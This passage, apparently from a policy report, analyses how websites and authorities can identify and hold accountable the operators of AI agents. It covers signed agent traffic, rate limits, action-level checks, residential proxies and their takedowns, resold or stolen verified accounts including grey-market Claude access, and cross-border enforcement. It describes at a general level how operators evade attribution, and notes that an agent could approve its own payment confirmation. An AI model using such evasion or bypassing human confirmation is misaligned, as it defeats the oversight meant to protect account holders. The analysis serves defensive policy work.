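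The share of agent traffic that is signed could change quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* that by October, Meta and OpenAI were sending 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security saw, with Meta's Muse alone sending 59%. Comet's share had fallen from 47% in May to 3.6%. Muse usually runs on a remote computer instead of the user's own, so Meta could sign its requests. Meta's decision could therefore determine whether most agent traffic is signed, even if no OpenClaw user changed anything. A rising share of signed traffic would be weak evidence of change among self-hosted agents.

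### Slowing agents down

The milder policy in *IDs for AI Systems* is to slow unidentified agents but still admit them. Chan and colleagues recommended it in 2024 only for limited experiments. The service itself would have to enforce the limit, because anyone could write a connecting program that ignored it. They also suggested that, as a reward, agents with identifiers might skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to detect software.

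Slowing unidentified agents does less harm than refusing them when a site mistakes a person for an agent, because the person can still use the site, though more slowly.

How well rate limiting works depends on what the service counts, which is often requests from each network address. In Cloudflare's example, a site might allow ten requests a second from an ordinary address and 100 from one that it thinks many people share. An operator with 200 ordinary addresses could then make 2,000 requests a second. Operators can easily get addresses through residential proxies, which relay traffic through household connections. Rate limits also don't stop an agent that can cause harm with a single request.

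A service can instead limit visitors by counting privacy tokens. With Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare has supported since 2019, an issuer checks something about a visitor, such as whether they solved a puzzle, and supplies single-use tokens. The site can verify a token but can't link it to the visitor's other tokens or earlier visits. An unidentified agent could use these tokens to get a fixed allowance without revealing its operator's name. But if the agent misbehaves, the issuer can't cancel the tokens already issued. Newer designs would let a visitor prove a good history with a service while staying anonymous. They would help a site control its traffic, but they are designed to keep the operator's identity hidden, even from someone the agent has harmed.

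### Limits on the action itself

A site can't count on agents to declare themselves, so Search Engine Journal argues that rules for undeclared agents have to rest on what they do. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, develops this idea into a policy for public services and established businesses. Loosemore is a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital and published the proposal in August. When an agent declares itself, the service would make three checks before any consequential action:

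1. Who sent the agent? The service checks the operator's digital signature and turns the agent away if there isn't one.
2. What did the person allow? The permission must cover this exact action, and it must not have expired or been cancelled.
3. Does the action fall within the service's own limits? These might include a spending cap, a list of permitted actions, and a fresh "are you sure?" to the person before anything unusual or irreversible.

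If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt, so they can see what the agent did and challenge it. Loosemore also wants a way to undo the result. If the request fails, the service gives a reason.

Many agents will never reach the first check, because an agent that operates its user's own browser or phone can send the same cookies, account details and device signals the person would. Loosemore would treat a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting. The service would then apply its limits to everyone logged in.

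Suppose an agent is using a customer's browser and tries to send £4,000 to a new payee because it has misread an email. The bank can't tell that software is clicking. But if the bank asks customers to confirm any payment over £500 to a new payee, it will hold this payment until the customer replies. The rule depends on the amount and the payee, which the bank knows for certain, so the agent can't avoid it by imitating a human more closely. The rule would also stop such a payment by a thief who had the customer's password.

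The confirmation has to reach the person through something the agent can't operate. If the agent can read the customer's texts or open the bank's app, it may be able to approve its own payment. The agent MJ Rathbun had its own accounts, so a request to confirm a post would probably have gone to the agent itself. Confirmation doesn't protect against an operator who wants the harm to happen, because the operator will say yes. A spending cap or a delay would still limit the damage from each account.

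These limits also don't deal well with large numbers of actions that are each acceptable. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each person may have been entitled to object. Loosemore says that *Know Your Agent* won't solve all of this, and is unsure whether methods that work for payments will suit benefits, health or housing.

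For most services, limits on actions look like a better starting point than default-deny because they protect customers from undeclared agents without requiring the service to detect those agents. But these limits don't identify the operator, and they mainly suit services with accounts and actions that can be delayed.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

Even an accurate detector can turn away many people if most visitors are human. Suppose a site gets a million human visits and 20,000 visits from disguised agents. A detector that catches 90% of the agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of the human visits would block 18,000 agent visits and 10,000 human visits, so more than a third of the blocked visits would be human.

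People who protect their privacy are especially likely to be among them. Someone using a virtual private network (VPN) shares an address with strangers, and some sites block shared addresses altogether. Cloudflare points out that some people don't know their connection passes through a VPN.

Disabled people may also lose access. Flanagan mentions using an agent to navigate websites because of a disability, and screen readers don't produce the pattern of clicks that a site expects from a sighted person with a mouse. It is unclear how often sites block such tools by mistake. Asking visitors to prove they have an approved device would also exclude people with older devices.

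The effect on researchers is easier to measure. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested four automated browser set-ups on 10,000 websites and found "soft blocks", in which a site responds but withholds its normal page, at 7–15% of them. Bot detection accounted for 82% of these blocks. Blocking depended on which company protected the site, not on the site's popularity, so researchers can't correct for it by sampling sites of different popularity. Of the web-measurement papers surveyed, 83% didn't report the problem. The study had no human visitors for comparison.

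Small developers may struggle to get the identifiers their agents need for access. According to Agent Community, developers must apply to join Cloudflare's signed-agent programme, follow its policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents that stop sending traffic. An OpenClaw agent run by one person would probably never qualify. Cloudflare said in July that it was opening up its verification process, but Lee and Becker concede that this kind of trust may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable".

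Blocking a shared agent can also shut out everyone else who uses it. In November, Cloudflare introduced a hashed user ID, a code that lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking the agent's other users (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). This works for agents that a company hosts, because the company knows which customer sent each request. Cloudflare's proposal deals separately with agents that run on the user's own machine, such as OpenClaw.

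Cloudflare expects blanket blocking to stop working once agents make up most web traffic, because a site would be turning away most of its visitors. It also worries that if sites can't tell useful visitors from harmful ones, more of them may require an account before showing anything, and people who have never used an agent would have to identify themselves to read an article.

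## Networks that hide where an agent's traffic comes from

A website that wants to slow or block unidentified agents often starts by checking their network addresses, because every request must include an address for the reply. Public records show which company controls an address and roughly where it is. The visitor is probably a program if the company is Amazon's cloud business, since few people browse from a data centre, and probably someone at home if it is a broadband provider. Usually only the provider can link the address to a subscriber.

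Many sites block all data-centre traffic, according to Ristić's *The Threat of Residential Proxies* (2026). Household addresses are harder to judge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) points out that providers keep reassigning them, household habits vary a lot, and blocking one almost certainly cuts off real people. Blocklists are also too slow. GreyNoise (2026), a security company, recorded 4 billion malicious sessions over 90 days and saw 78% of the household addresses involved no more than twice. Those sessions targeted equipment such as routers and gateways, not ordinary web pages, but a website's blocklist would also be too slow to stop an address that somebody uses once and drops.

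### Who relays the traffic

An operator can hide an agent's own address by sending its traffic through someone else's machine. The website then sees that machine's address.

| Method | Whose machine the website sees | Did its owner agree? | Who could link the traffic to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | A server that the VPN company owns or rents | Yes | The VPN company, if it keeps logs |
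| Tor | A volunteer's server, usually the last of three in a chain | Yes | No single volunteer, since none of them sees both the user and the website |
| Residential proxy | A phone, television or other device in somebody's home | Often not knowingly | The company that sold the access, if it keeps logs and knows its customer |

Tor publishes a list of the servers where traffic leaves its network, and VPN companies mostly use data-centre addresses, so a site can recognise much of this traffic. Traffic from a residential proxy is harder to recognise because its address looks like that of a home internet connection.

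Proxy companies get these addresses largely by paying app developers to include their code. Spur, which tracks proxies, found such code in 42% of the apps for LG's smart televisions and more than a quarter of those for Samsung's, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site. Some cheap streaming boxes come with it already installed. Researchers disagree about how much of this is malware. The Institute for Security and Technology says very few of the devices are infected, while Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* found active malware infections at 15% of the addresses it observed. The findings may differ partly because hidden proxy code in a game can be classed as malware or as something the user accepted in the terms of use. Many owners don't know that strangers are using their connection.

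A residential proxy is worse for attribution than having no address, because the address leads to the wrong person. If MJ Rathbun had used one, GitHub's logs might have shown the address of a stranger's television. The stranger would have had to show that the traffic only passed through their home. The operator's internet provider could have seen a connection to the proxy company, but not which sites the agent visited.

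A proxy hides less than its sellers suggest. It doesn't change a model company's account records, and a household address doesn't make software behave like a person. *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*, an iTnews article, cites a Cloudflare spokesperson who said the company can distinguish bots from people by many signals besides the address. Cloudflare sells bot detection, so it has a commercial interest in making that claim.

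### Identifiers that get lost on the way

An agent's identifier can also disappear when its operator is doing nothing wrong, depending on whether the service in the middle forwards the agent's request or makes a new one.

VPNs, Tor and ordinary proxies forward an agent's traffic. Most web traffic is encrypted between the sender and the website, so these relays usually can't read a request or remove anything from it. Other services, such as Firecrawl, fetch the page themselves and return its contents to the agent, so the website receives a request written by the service.

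| Identifier | If a relay forwards the request | If another service makes its own request |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Replaced | Replaced |
| Name in the User-Agent | Still there | Usually lost |
| Digital signature | Still there and still valid | Lost, though the service may add its own |
| Login to an account on the site | Still there | Lost, unless the operator shares the login |

A signature stays valid when a request is forwarded because the agent calculates it from parts of the request, such as the website's name and an expiry time, but not the network address. This gives signatures a practical advantage over the lists of agent addresses that some makers publish, since an agent using a VPN would fail a check against the list but pass a check of its signature.

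An operator could therefore hide a home IP address from a website and still be answerable to whoever issued the agent's key. However, a site that blocks every Tor address will reject an agent using Tor before checking its signature. Some corporate security systems also decrypt employees' traffic and alter it. If one changes a signed part of a request, the signature check fails, and the website can't easily tell the altered request from a forgery.

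A service that fetches pages for agents could fix the problem by signing its requests in its own name and recording which customer asked for each page. An investigator would then have one more company to contact, but would know to start with that service.

### Two large takedowns in 2026

Two of the largest residential proxy networks were disrupted within six months of each other, which gives some idea of how losing a large seller affects the supply of proxies.

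In January, Google took down the domains that IPIDEA, a Chinese company behind many proxy brands, used to control the devices, and Android phones began removing apps that contained IPIDEA's code. In one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 of the hacking groups it tracks using IPIDEA's addresses, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*.

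On 2 July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, whose parent company, Alarum Technologies, is listed on Nasdaq. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that the network had at least 2 million devices and counts 316 clusters of hacking activity that used suspected NetNut addresses in one week of June. These counts show that many attackers used both networks, but not what share of the customers were attackers.

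Black Lotus Labs' *symbiotic parasites the modern proxy ecosystem*, which draws on traffic across the internet backbone run by the lab's parent company, Lumen, found IPIDEA working again within hours. IPIDEA's pool of devices stayed about 25% smaller for months, then passed its old size in early July, at close to ten million addresses a day. GreyNoise puts the initial loss at 40% and reports that the operators filled the gap with data-centre servers within weeks. Those servers would have been a poor substitute for home devices if customers wanted their traffic to look as if it came from households.

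NetNut collapsed within days of the seizure. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* recorded about 1.2 million of its addresses an hour before the seizure and almost none three days later. NetNut's owner, Alarum Technologies, suspended the network's services, according to Globes' *Alarum Technologies slumps following FBI probe*. Later in July, Alarum cut a third of its staff and was still deciding whether to restore the services. A listed company has more to lose by continuing to run such a network than an anonymous botnet operator does.

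But the customers could switch to other sellers. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed that when proxy operators lose their own devices, they buy capacity from competitors and resell it. A proxy researcher told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that NetNut had itself gained a lot of business after IPIDEA's disruption. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* found that about nine in ten IPIDEA addresses also appeared in other sellers' pools. Across the whole market, 46% of addresses appeared in more than one pool.

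Layer3 Intel tested how much of NetNut's supply disappeared after the takedown. It took the 33 million addresses it had seen on NetNut in the final 30 days and looked for them on other proxy networks over the next 14 days. Because home addresses normally come and go, it ran the same test from a date in early June, before the takedown, for comparison. Of the addresses seen on NetNut in the last two days, 79% turned up elsewhere, compared with 86% in June. Layer3 Intel estimates that the takedown removed about 1.06 million of the 33 million addresses, or roughly 3%, beyond normal turnover.

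Google says the same operation removed millions of devices from NetNut's pool. Both figures could be right, because Google was describing one seller's pool and Layer3 Intel was describing the market. Layer3 Intel also accuses Google of choosing targets to protect its search results from scrapers, but the address counts don't depend on whether that is true. A more serious limitation is that addresses don't match devices one to one. An internet provider may have reassigned an address to a different household, or two devices in one home may carry traffic for different sellers.

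Some takedowns have done more lasting damage. NetNut's main botnet shrank by around 15% when IPIDEA went down and never fully recovered. NSOCKS, a smaller service that Lumen disrupted in 2024, struggled for six months and warned customers that its replacement addresses might be worse. In *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow*, a Lumen researcher told CyberScoop that the team had never seen anyone rebuild as fast as IPIDEA. This research counts only addresses, so it can't show whether prices rose or attackers gave up. Losing one seller is probably a minor nuisance for someone who runs a single agent and needs only a few addresses.

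### How much of the demand comes from AI

AI companies need large amounts of text and images from the web, and websites increasingly block the data-centre addresses that their scrapers would normally use. In May 2026, NetNut's parent, Alarum Technologies (2026), told investors that its monthly traffic had grown from about 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes) at the start of 2025 to more than 50 petabytes, and credited AI labs and large technology companies. Alarum had an incentive to present itself as an AI company, but researchers who track proxies also think AI is driving demand.

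Alarum's revenue grew by only 64% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. If those figures are comparable, its revenue per petabyte fell by over 80%. The founder of Synthient, another proxy-tracking company, told iTnews that falling prices were largely due to networks built on botnets. Attackers can buy the same cheap proxies as scrapers, and the scrapers' traffic makes theirs harder to spot.

Scrapers can avoid per-address rate limits by spreading their requests across many IP addresses. In May, the security firm Qurium traced scraping of websites it hosts to more than 1.4 million addresses, with the requests spread evenly among them.

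There is much less evidence about agents that act for individual users. Ristić writes that people add to demand by wanting their AI tools to have the same web access they have, but gives no figures. Alarum planned to launch products for agents in the second half of 2026, which suggests that it was preparing for a future market more than serving an existing one. Most of the measured growth seems to come from companies collecting data in bulk.

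### Could proxy sellers identify their customers?

Many people have good reasons to hide their IP address. A journalist may not want a company to notice an investigation, and someone leaving a violent partner may not want websites to know which town they are in. An agent working for either of them needs the same protection. Tor or a VPN can often provide it through machines whose owners agreed to carry the traffic.

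The case for residential proxies is narrower. Businesses use them to compare prices, test apps and see the advertisements shown in a particular city, and security researchers use them to look at a malicious site without alerting its owner. These customers need to look like a household to the website, but most could give their names to the proxy company. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) quotes a head of security who thought that even the honest uses didn't justify the harm.

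Before the seizure, Alarum said that NetNut ran KYC checks on its customers. Spur disputed this in June, reporting that an individual could sign up, pay and start sending traffic without any meaningful check. It added that resellers of the same addresses typically checked nothing, and that a throwaway email address and $5 in cryptocurrency were enough to buy access. A rule for proxy sellers would therefore have to cover resellers too, perhaps by making the original seller responsible for them, as the US proposal for cloud hosts would have done.

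Even accurate records might be hard to use. An investigator starts with a household IP address and a time, and must work out which company sold access to that address. IPinfo told iTnews that it had seen single addresses in as many as 101 sellers' pools at once. The investigator might have to ask dozens of companies, and each would need to have logged which customer used which address and when. About half of the malicious networks that Black Lotus Labs tracks are Chinese-run, which would put many sellers outside the reach of an American or European rule.

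It may be easier to cut off the supply of devices. Far fewer companies run television app stores than sell proxies, and LG and Samsung moved to ban proxy code from theirs in the summer of 2026. Those bans don't cover unbranded streaming boxes, but shops could stop selling the worst ones. Internet providers could also block the servers that control the devices, as Black Lotus Labs urges. These measures would make household addresses scarcer and probably more expensive, even if nobody found out who had been renting them.

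## Verified accounts that are borrowed, rented or stolen

A model company, a bank or a proxy seller can check a customer's passport and still not know who is using the account a month later. The check shows only that somebody presented one person's documents when the account opened. That person may since have lent the account to a friend, sold it or lost it to a thief. The change is harder to notice when an agent uses the account, because software does the work whoever controls it, and even an honest owner may leave the account alone for days.

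### Who ends up with the blame

Suppose GitHub had required a passport for every account, and MJ Rathbun's operator had used an account verified in somebody else's name. A court could have obtained a name from GitHub, but it would have been the wrong one. How much that name would have helped depends on where the operator got the account.

If a friend had lent the account, investigators would have suspected the friend first. But the friend could have told them who borrowed it, so the loan would probably have delayed the investigation without stopping it.

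Someone who takes a small payment to pass an identity check and hand over the login may never learn the buyer's name. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), which draws partly on informal conversations, describes middlemen who recruit people in lower-income countries to pass identity checks for others. Buyers can later reuse a recruit's face to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the recruit with legal trouble and a damaged reputation.

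A reseller opens accounts and sells access to many customers at once. The vendor can identify only the reseller, and if it suspends the account, customers who did nothing wrong lose access too. The reseller's server handles every prompt and answer, so it may hold the records an investigator needs, but a business that breaks the vendor's rules has good reason not to share them. Some resellers sign business agreements through shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). The vendor's customer may then exist only on paper.

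The owner of a stolen account never agreed to let anyone else use it but still has to show that somebody else did. That could be especially hard for someone who runs their own agents, since the logs would show software acting under the owner's login whether the owner or the thief was running it.

### What accounts cost

Most of the price evidence concerns weak checks. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), the largest study, tracks the daily price of getting past the text-message check for new accounts across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The averages in the table are for the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

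*Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) collected asking prices for victims' devices and accounts. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) estimated sales on a criminal market for stolen user profiles, which buyers use to impersonate the victims. By its less conservative estimate, the market sold about 28,000 profiles for a total of $715,000 over several months of 2021.

| What the buyer gets | Price |
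|---|---|
| A text-message check passed for one account, UK | $0.10 |
| The same, US | $0.26 |
| The same, Australia | $3.24 |
| The same, Japan | $4.93 |
| Access to a victim's device | Typically $1–20 |
| One stolen online account | $1–30 |
| A stolen user profile | About $25 |
| An iris scan from a recruited person | Under $30 |

The University of Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. A stricter system can therefore make an account much more expensive. An account in Japan costs about 19 times as much as one in the US, though still less than $5. The iris scans Qian mentions came from people in Cambodia and Kenya and were for Worldcoin, a project that uses such scans to tell people apart. Their price is the closest figure here to the price of a real person's identity, but an account that requires a passport and a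 live selfie might cost more.

Advertised prices for established social media accounts are much higher and probably less informative. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 accounts on one marketplace with asking prices totalling $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. The 1,590 sales with disclosed prices averaged about $730. Buyers there are mostly paying for an audience. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024), only 185 of 38,253 accounts for sale were advertised as verified by the platform. All 185 were YouTube accounts, and none of the listings linked to the channel, so a reader could not confirm the claim.

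### Resold access to AI models

The best-documented trade in AI accounts is in access to Anthropic's Claude models, which the company does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on the answers. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

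This is Anthropic's account, and none of the three labs it accused had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Other vendors have a similar problem. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which wouldn't look odd for one busy programmer. Anthropic still says it traced each campaign to a company with high confidence. Some accounts shared payment methods and timing, and details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But this was a coordinated operation with a great deal of traffic to compare, and a vendor would have far less evidence from one agent on one borrowed account.

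Qian argues that the three companies are a small part of a much larger market whose customers include students, professors and hobbyists. These customers typically pay 70–90% less than the official price. Some of the discount comes from sharing subscriptions or reselling unused allowances, and some from accounts opened with stolen cards, though nobody seems to know how much.

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, but resellers continued to sell access to Claude. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported in October that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access, according to one occupant. IANS, relaying a South Korean newspaper, puts the number of such businesses across China in the tens of thousands. *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3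 млрд* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, describes middlemen who in November were constantly looking for replacements for blocked accounts. These reports don't show how well checking every user would work, because Anthropic asks only selected users for ID.

Resale can also leave the vendor with no record at all. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four of the services have since closed. The researchers also tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a check of whether the answers came from the advertised model. An operator might therefore believe that an agent runs on one company's model when the reseller is using another's. If an investigator then asked the advertised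 company to search its logs, the search would find no record of the agent.

Attackers also use resold access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The article gives no breakdown between open models and resellers.

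An attacker who can no longer buy an account may be able to download a model instead. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro comparable on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. It cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models have made since. Better checks on vendors' accounts might therefore keep attackers from using the newest models, but not models that were among the best a few months earlier.

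### When a higher price deters abuse

An identity check that people can evade may still be useful if evading it is expensive. Suppose a spammer needs 10,000 accounts, and each one earns $1 before the platform closes it. A fraudster needs only five accounts, including spares, and expects to steal $20,000, or $4,000 per account. These earnings are invented. The first two account prices below are the US and Japanese averages, and $30 stands in for the price of an account in a recruited person's name.

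| Price per account | Spammer's result per account | Spammer's total | Fraudster's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | $0.74 profit | $7,400 profit | $19,999 profit |
| $4.93 | $3.93 loss | $39,300 loss | $19,975 profit |
| $30 | $29 loss | $290,000 loss | $19,850 profit |

Ignoring other costs, abuse is profitable whenever an account earns more than it costs. At Japanese prices, this spammer would lose money, but the fraudster's profit would barely change. To stop the fraud by price alone, a check would have to raise the cost of an account above $4,000, which seems infeasible when a stolen profile sells for about $25.

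MJ Rathbun's operator needed only one account and apparently wasn't trying to make money, so the calculation hardly applies. A check might still have stopped them, because someone willing to set up a free account may not want to deal with criminals to get a verified one, and that reluctance could matter more than the $30.

The price of a check also overstates what an abuser pays per account if one phone number can verify several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines this with prices and records from Google accounts in 2013–14. In those records, 58% of the abusive accounts used numbers shared by five or more accounts. At the prices of the time, assuming a separate number for each account overstated the abuser's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. If the $4.93 in the example above bought a number that worked for five accounts, each account would cost about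 99 cents, and the spammer would make $140 instead of losing $39,300.

Failed attempts raise the cost of each usable account. When the University of Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and more than 90% with another. If a spammer paid 26 cents per attempt and only 21% worked, each usable account would cost $1.24, and the spammer would lose money. A platform that gets better at spotting suspicious phone numbers can therefore make abuse more expensive without asking honest users for another document.

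### Repeated checks, limits and liability

A service could repeat the identity check from time to time, or whenever an account starts to behave differently. This would work best against thieves and buyers who have lost touch with the person who passed the first check. It would do little to stop a friend or paid account holder who is willing to take another selfie. Passing the check also shows only that the verified person was present at that moment, and the agent could go back to working for somebody else a minute later.

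Honest users would put up with the interruptions and trust the company with more pictures of their faces. If a company rechecked a million honest customers every month and wrongly rejected one in a thousand, it would lock out 1,000 people a month. An agent that works overnight might stop until its owner woke up. More selective checks also burden honest users. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because fraudsters most often exploited those routes, so genuine students and security researchers will presumably face more paperwork.

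Limiting the number of accounts per phone number appears to cost honest users less than raising prices. Maleki and colleagues compared several remedies using the same older prices, including one case in which a single-use code cost 14 cents and a SIM card 42 cents. A limit of three accounts per number removed the abuser's saving from sharing a number across accounts, and a person with one account paid nothing extra. An added charge on every account would have more than doubled the honest person's cost and still left the abuser some of the saving. Raising the price of the single-use code was worse, because only honest people were buying it.

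A limit on accounts per phone number would inconvenience a family that shares a phone, or someone with separate accounts for work and home, and Maleki and colleagues did not account for this. A limit per person would be harder to get around. A reseller with 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people, who would cost $600,000 at $30 each. But a limit that applied across several companies would require them to compare customers, creating the kind of linked record that Flanagan worries about. Someone who runs 50 harmless agents might also need an exemption.

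The law could hold people liable for what others do with their accounts. This would probably discourage casual lending, especially by people with savings to lose. It would have less effect on people who need the money and have nothing a court could take, and it would be unfair to victims of theft. A reasonable rule would treat people who knowingly lend or sell an account differently from those who have one stolen, and would excuse owners who report a theft promptly. Courts would still have to decide whether an owner who claims to have been hacked was actually paid for the account.

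Penalizing suppliers avoids some of that unfairness. In April 2025, the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that suppliers use to verify accounts in bulk. The law had not taken effect when the University of Cambridge published its findings that December, so the price data could not yet show whether it worked. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications registered in Russia, but sellers based there still offered ones registered in other countries.

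## Operators and hosts in countries without the rule

An agent's operator, like the Russian sellers of foreign-registered accounts, can exploit differences between countries' laws. The operator, the machine, the model's publisher and the person harmed can all be in different countries, and perhaps only one of those countries requires agents to carry identifiers.

### One theft in four countries

Suppose only Canada has such a rule. An operator in St Petersburg rents a server in a Dutch data centre and installs an open-weight model from a Chinese company to run an agent. The agent uses a stolen password to take $5,000 from a retired teacher's account at a Canadian bank.

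| What is there | What that country could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, in Russia | Question or arrest the operator | It has no identification rule and rarely hands over its citizens |
| The machine, in the Netherlands | Seize the server and demand the host's customer records | Its police need grounds under Dutch law, and the records may be false |
| The model's publisher, in China | Order changes to future models | The publisher doesn't know who runs its model and can't recall copies |
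| The victim and the bank, in Canada | Make the bank check agents, and charge the operator | Its police can't make arrests in Russia or seize servers in the Netherlands |

Canada would have a good legal claim because the theft had effects there. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists several places whose law might apply to an AI system, including where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects live. According to *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026), states usually justify applying their law abroad by pointing to effects at home, the offender's nationality, a threat to the state itself, or a foreign company's access to their market. But Canada would still need another government's help or leverage over a company to get hold of the operator or the server.

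### Rules for companies that serve a market

A country has leverage over foreign companies that want its customers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. California's AI laws depend on where the user is, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). One of them covers only systems with more than a million monthly users. Britain has been making companies liable for failing to prevent offences such as fraud and bribery abroad, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects it to treat offences involving AI the same way.

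Ignoring such rules can be expensive. OKX, a large cryptocurrency exchange based in the Seychelles, officially barred Americans but served them anyway, and its staff told some how to get around the ban by giving false information. In February 2025 it pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed business in the United States and agreed to pay more than $504 million, according to FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026).

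An operator who runs one agent has no sales to lose and will never have a million users, so market rules are more useful against the model vendors, hosts and exchanges that the operator depends on.

### Hosts that ignore complaints

Hosts known in the trade as "bulletproof" attract criminals by promising to ignore complaints and police inquiries. In March 2026, Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host of this kind, advertised a protection plan for customers who had drawn an official police request. It would move the customer's server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). A rule requiring Virtualine to identify its customers would achieve nothing by itself.

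However, such a host still needs a data centre, a larger network to carry its traffic and a domain name where customers can find it. In October, American prosecutors seized virtualine.net under a court order. They didn't need Russia's help, because an American company runs the .net registry. The seizure may not have stopped the service. The Department of Justice said that Virtualine was still hosting a site that sold sexual images of children, despite warnings from police in three countries. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) quotes the research firm TRM Labs, which points out that losing a domain makes a host harder to find but doesn't show that its customers have lost their servers.

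Governments also use sanctions, which freeze a company's assets and forbid people to do business with it. Sanctions apply to named people and companies, so a host can try to escape them by changing its name. The United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian host, in July 2025. Less than three weeks later, the security firm Silent Push saw Aeza's network addresses start moving to a company called Hypercore. That November, the US Treasury announced further sanctions with Britain and Australia and named Hypercore as a front for Aeza, according to the Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025). VSquare reports that the EU had not joined the sanctions, so Aeza could keep operating in Europe.

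The best-documented case is Stark Industries, a host that has been a frequent source of Russian cyberattacks. The EU sanctioned its Moldovan owners and one of their companies in May 2025, but the press had reported the plan about 12 days earlier. The owners moved many of Stark's internet addresses to a new Moldovan company, and the service took a new name under a Dutch company, WorkTitans. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) cites the security firm Recorded Future, which found no significant or lasting disruption and called the sanctions "largely ineffective".

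Much of this move happened only on paper. Researchers compared technical fingerprints from the old and new networks and found that both used the same physical machines, according to webhosting.today (2026). On 22 May 2026, Dutch investigators raided two data centres, seized about 800 servers and arrested two men. The Record reports that one allegedly ran a company that took over the infrastructure, and the other allegedly ran the company that connected it to the internet. The second company, MIRhosting, has since published its own review of its network data, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*.

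News reports from the week of the raid are too early to show whether Stark's customers found another host. But replacing 800 servers takes more money and time than registering a company. The Netherlands could seize the servers because they were on its territory, even though their owners were not.

The same powers can harm people who have done nothing like this. *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court who lost her Amazon account, credit card and Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned her. Dutch police also seized a server from the Italian internet provider Autistici/Inventati at the request of American authorities. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request* says the seizure raised questions about how exposed European infrastructure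 is to American legal measures. If services had to refuse everyone on a government's list of bad operators, that government could add its critics to the list.

### Asking another government for help

If a host won't answer a foreign police force, investigators can use mutual legal assistance. Typically, the police send a request through their own government to the government of the host's country, which checks it and may ask a court to order the host to hand over records. The answer comes back by the same route. Requests about offshore exchanges can take months, or up to a year, according to FATF.

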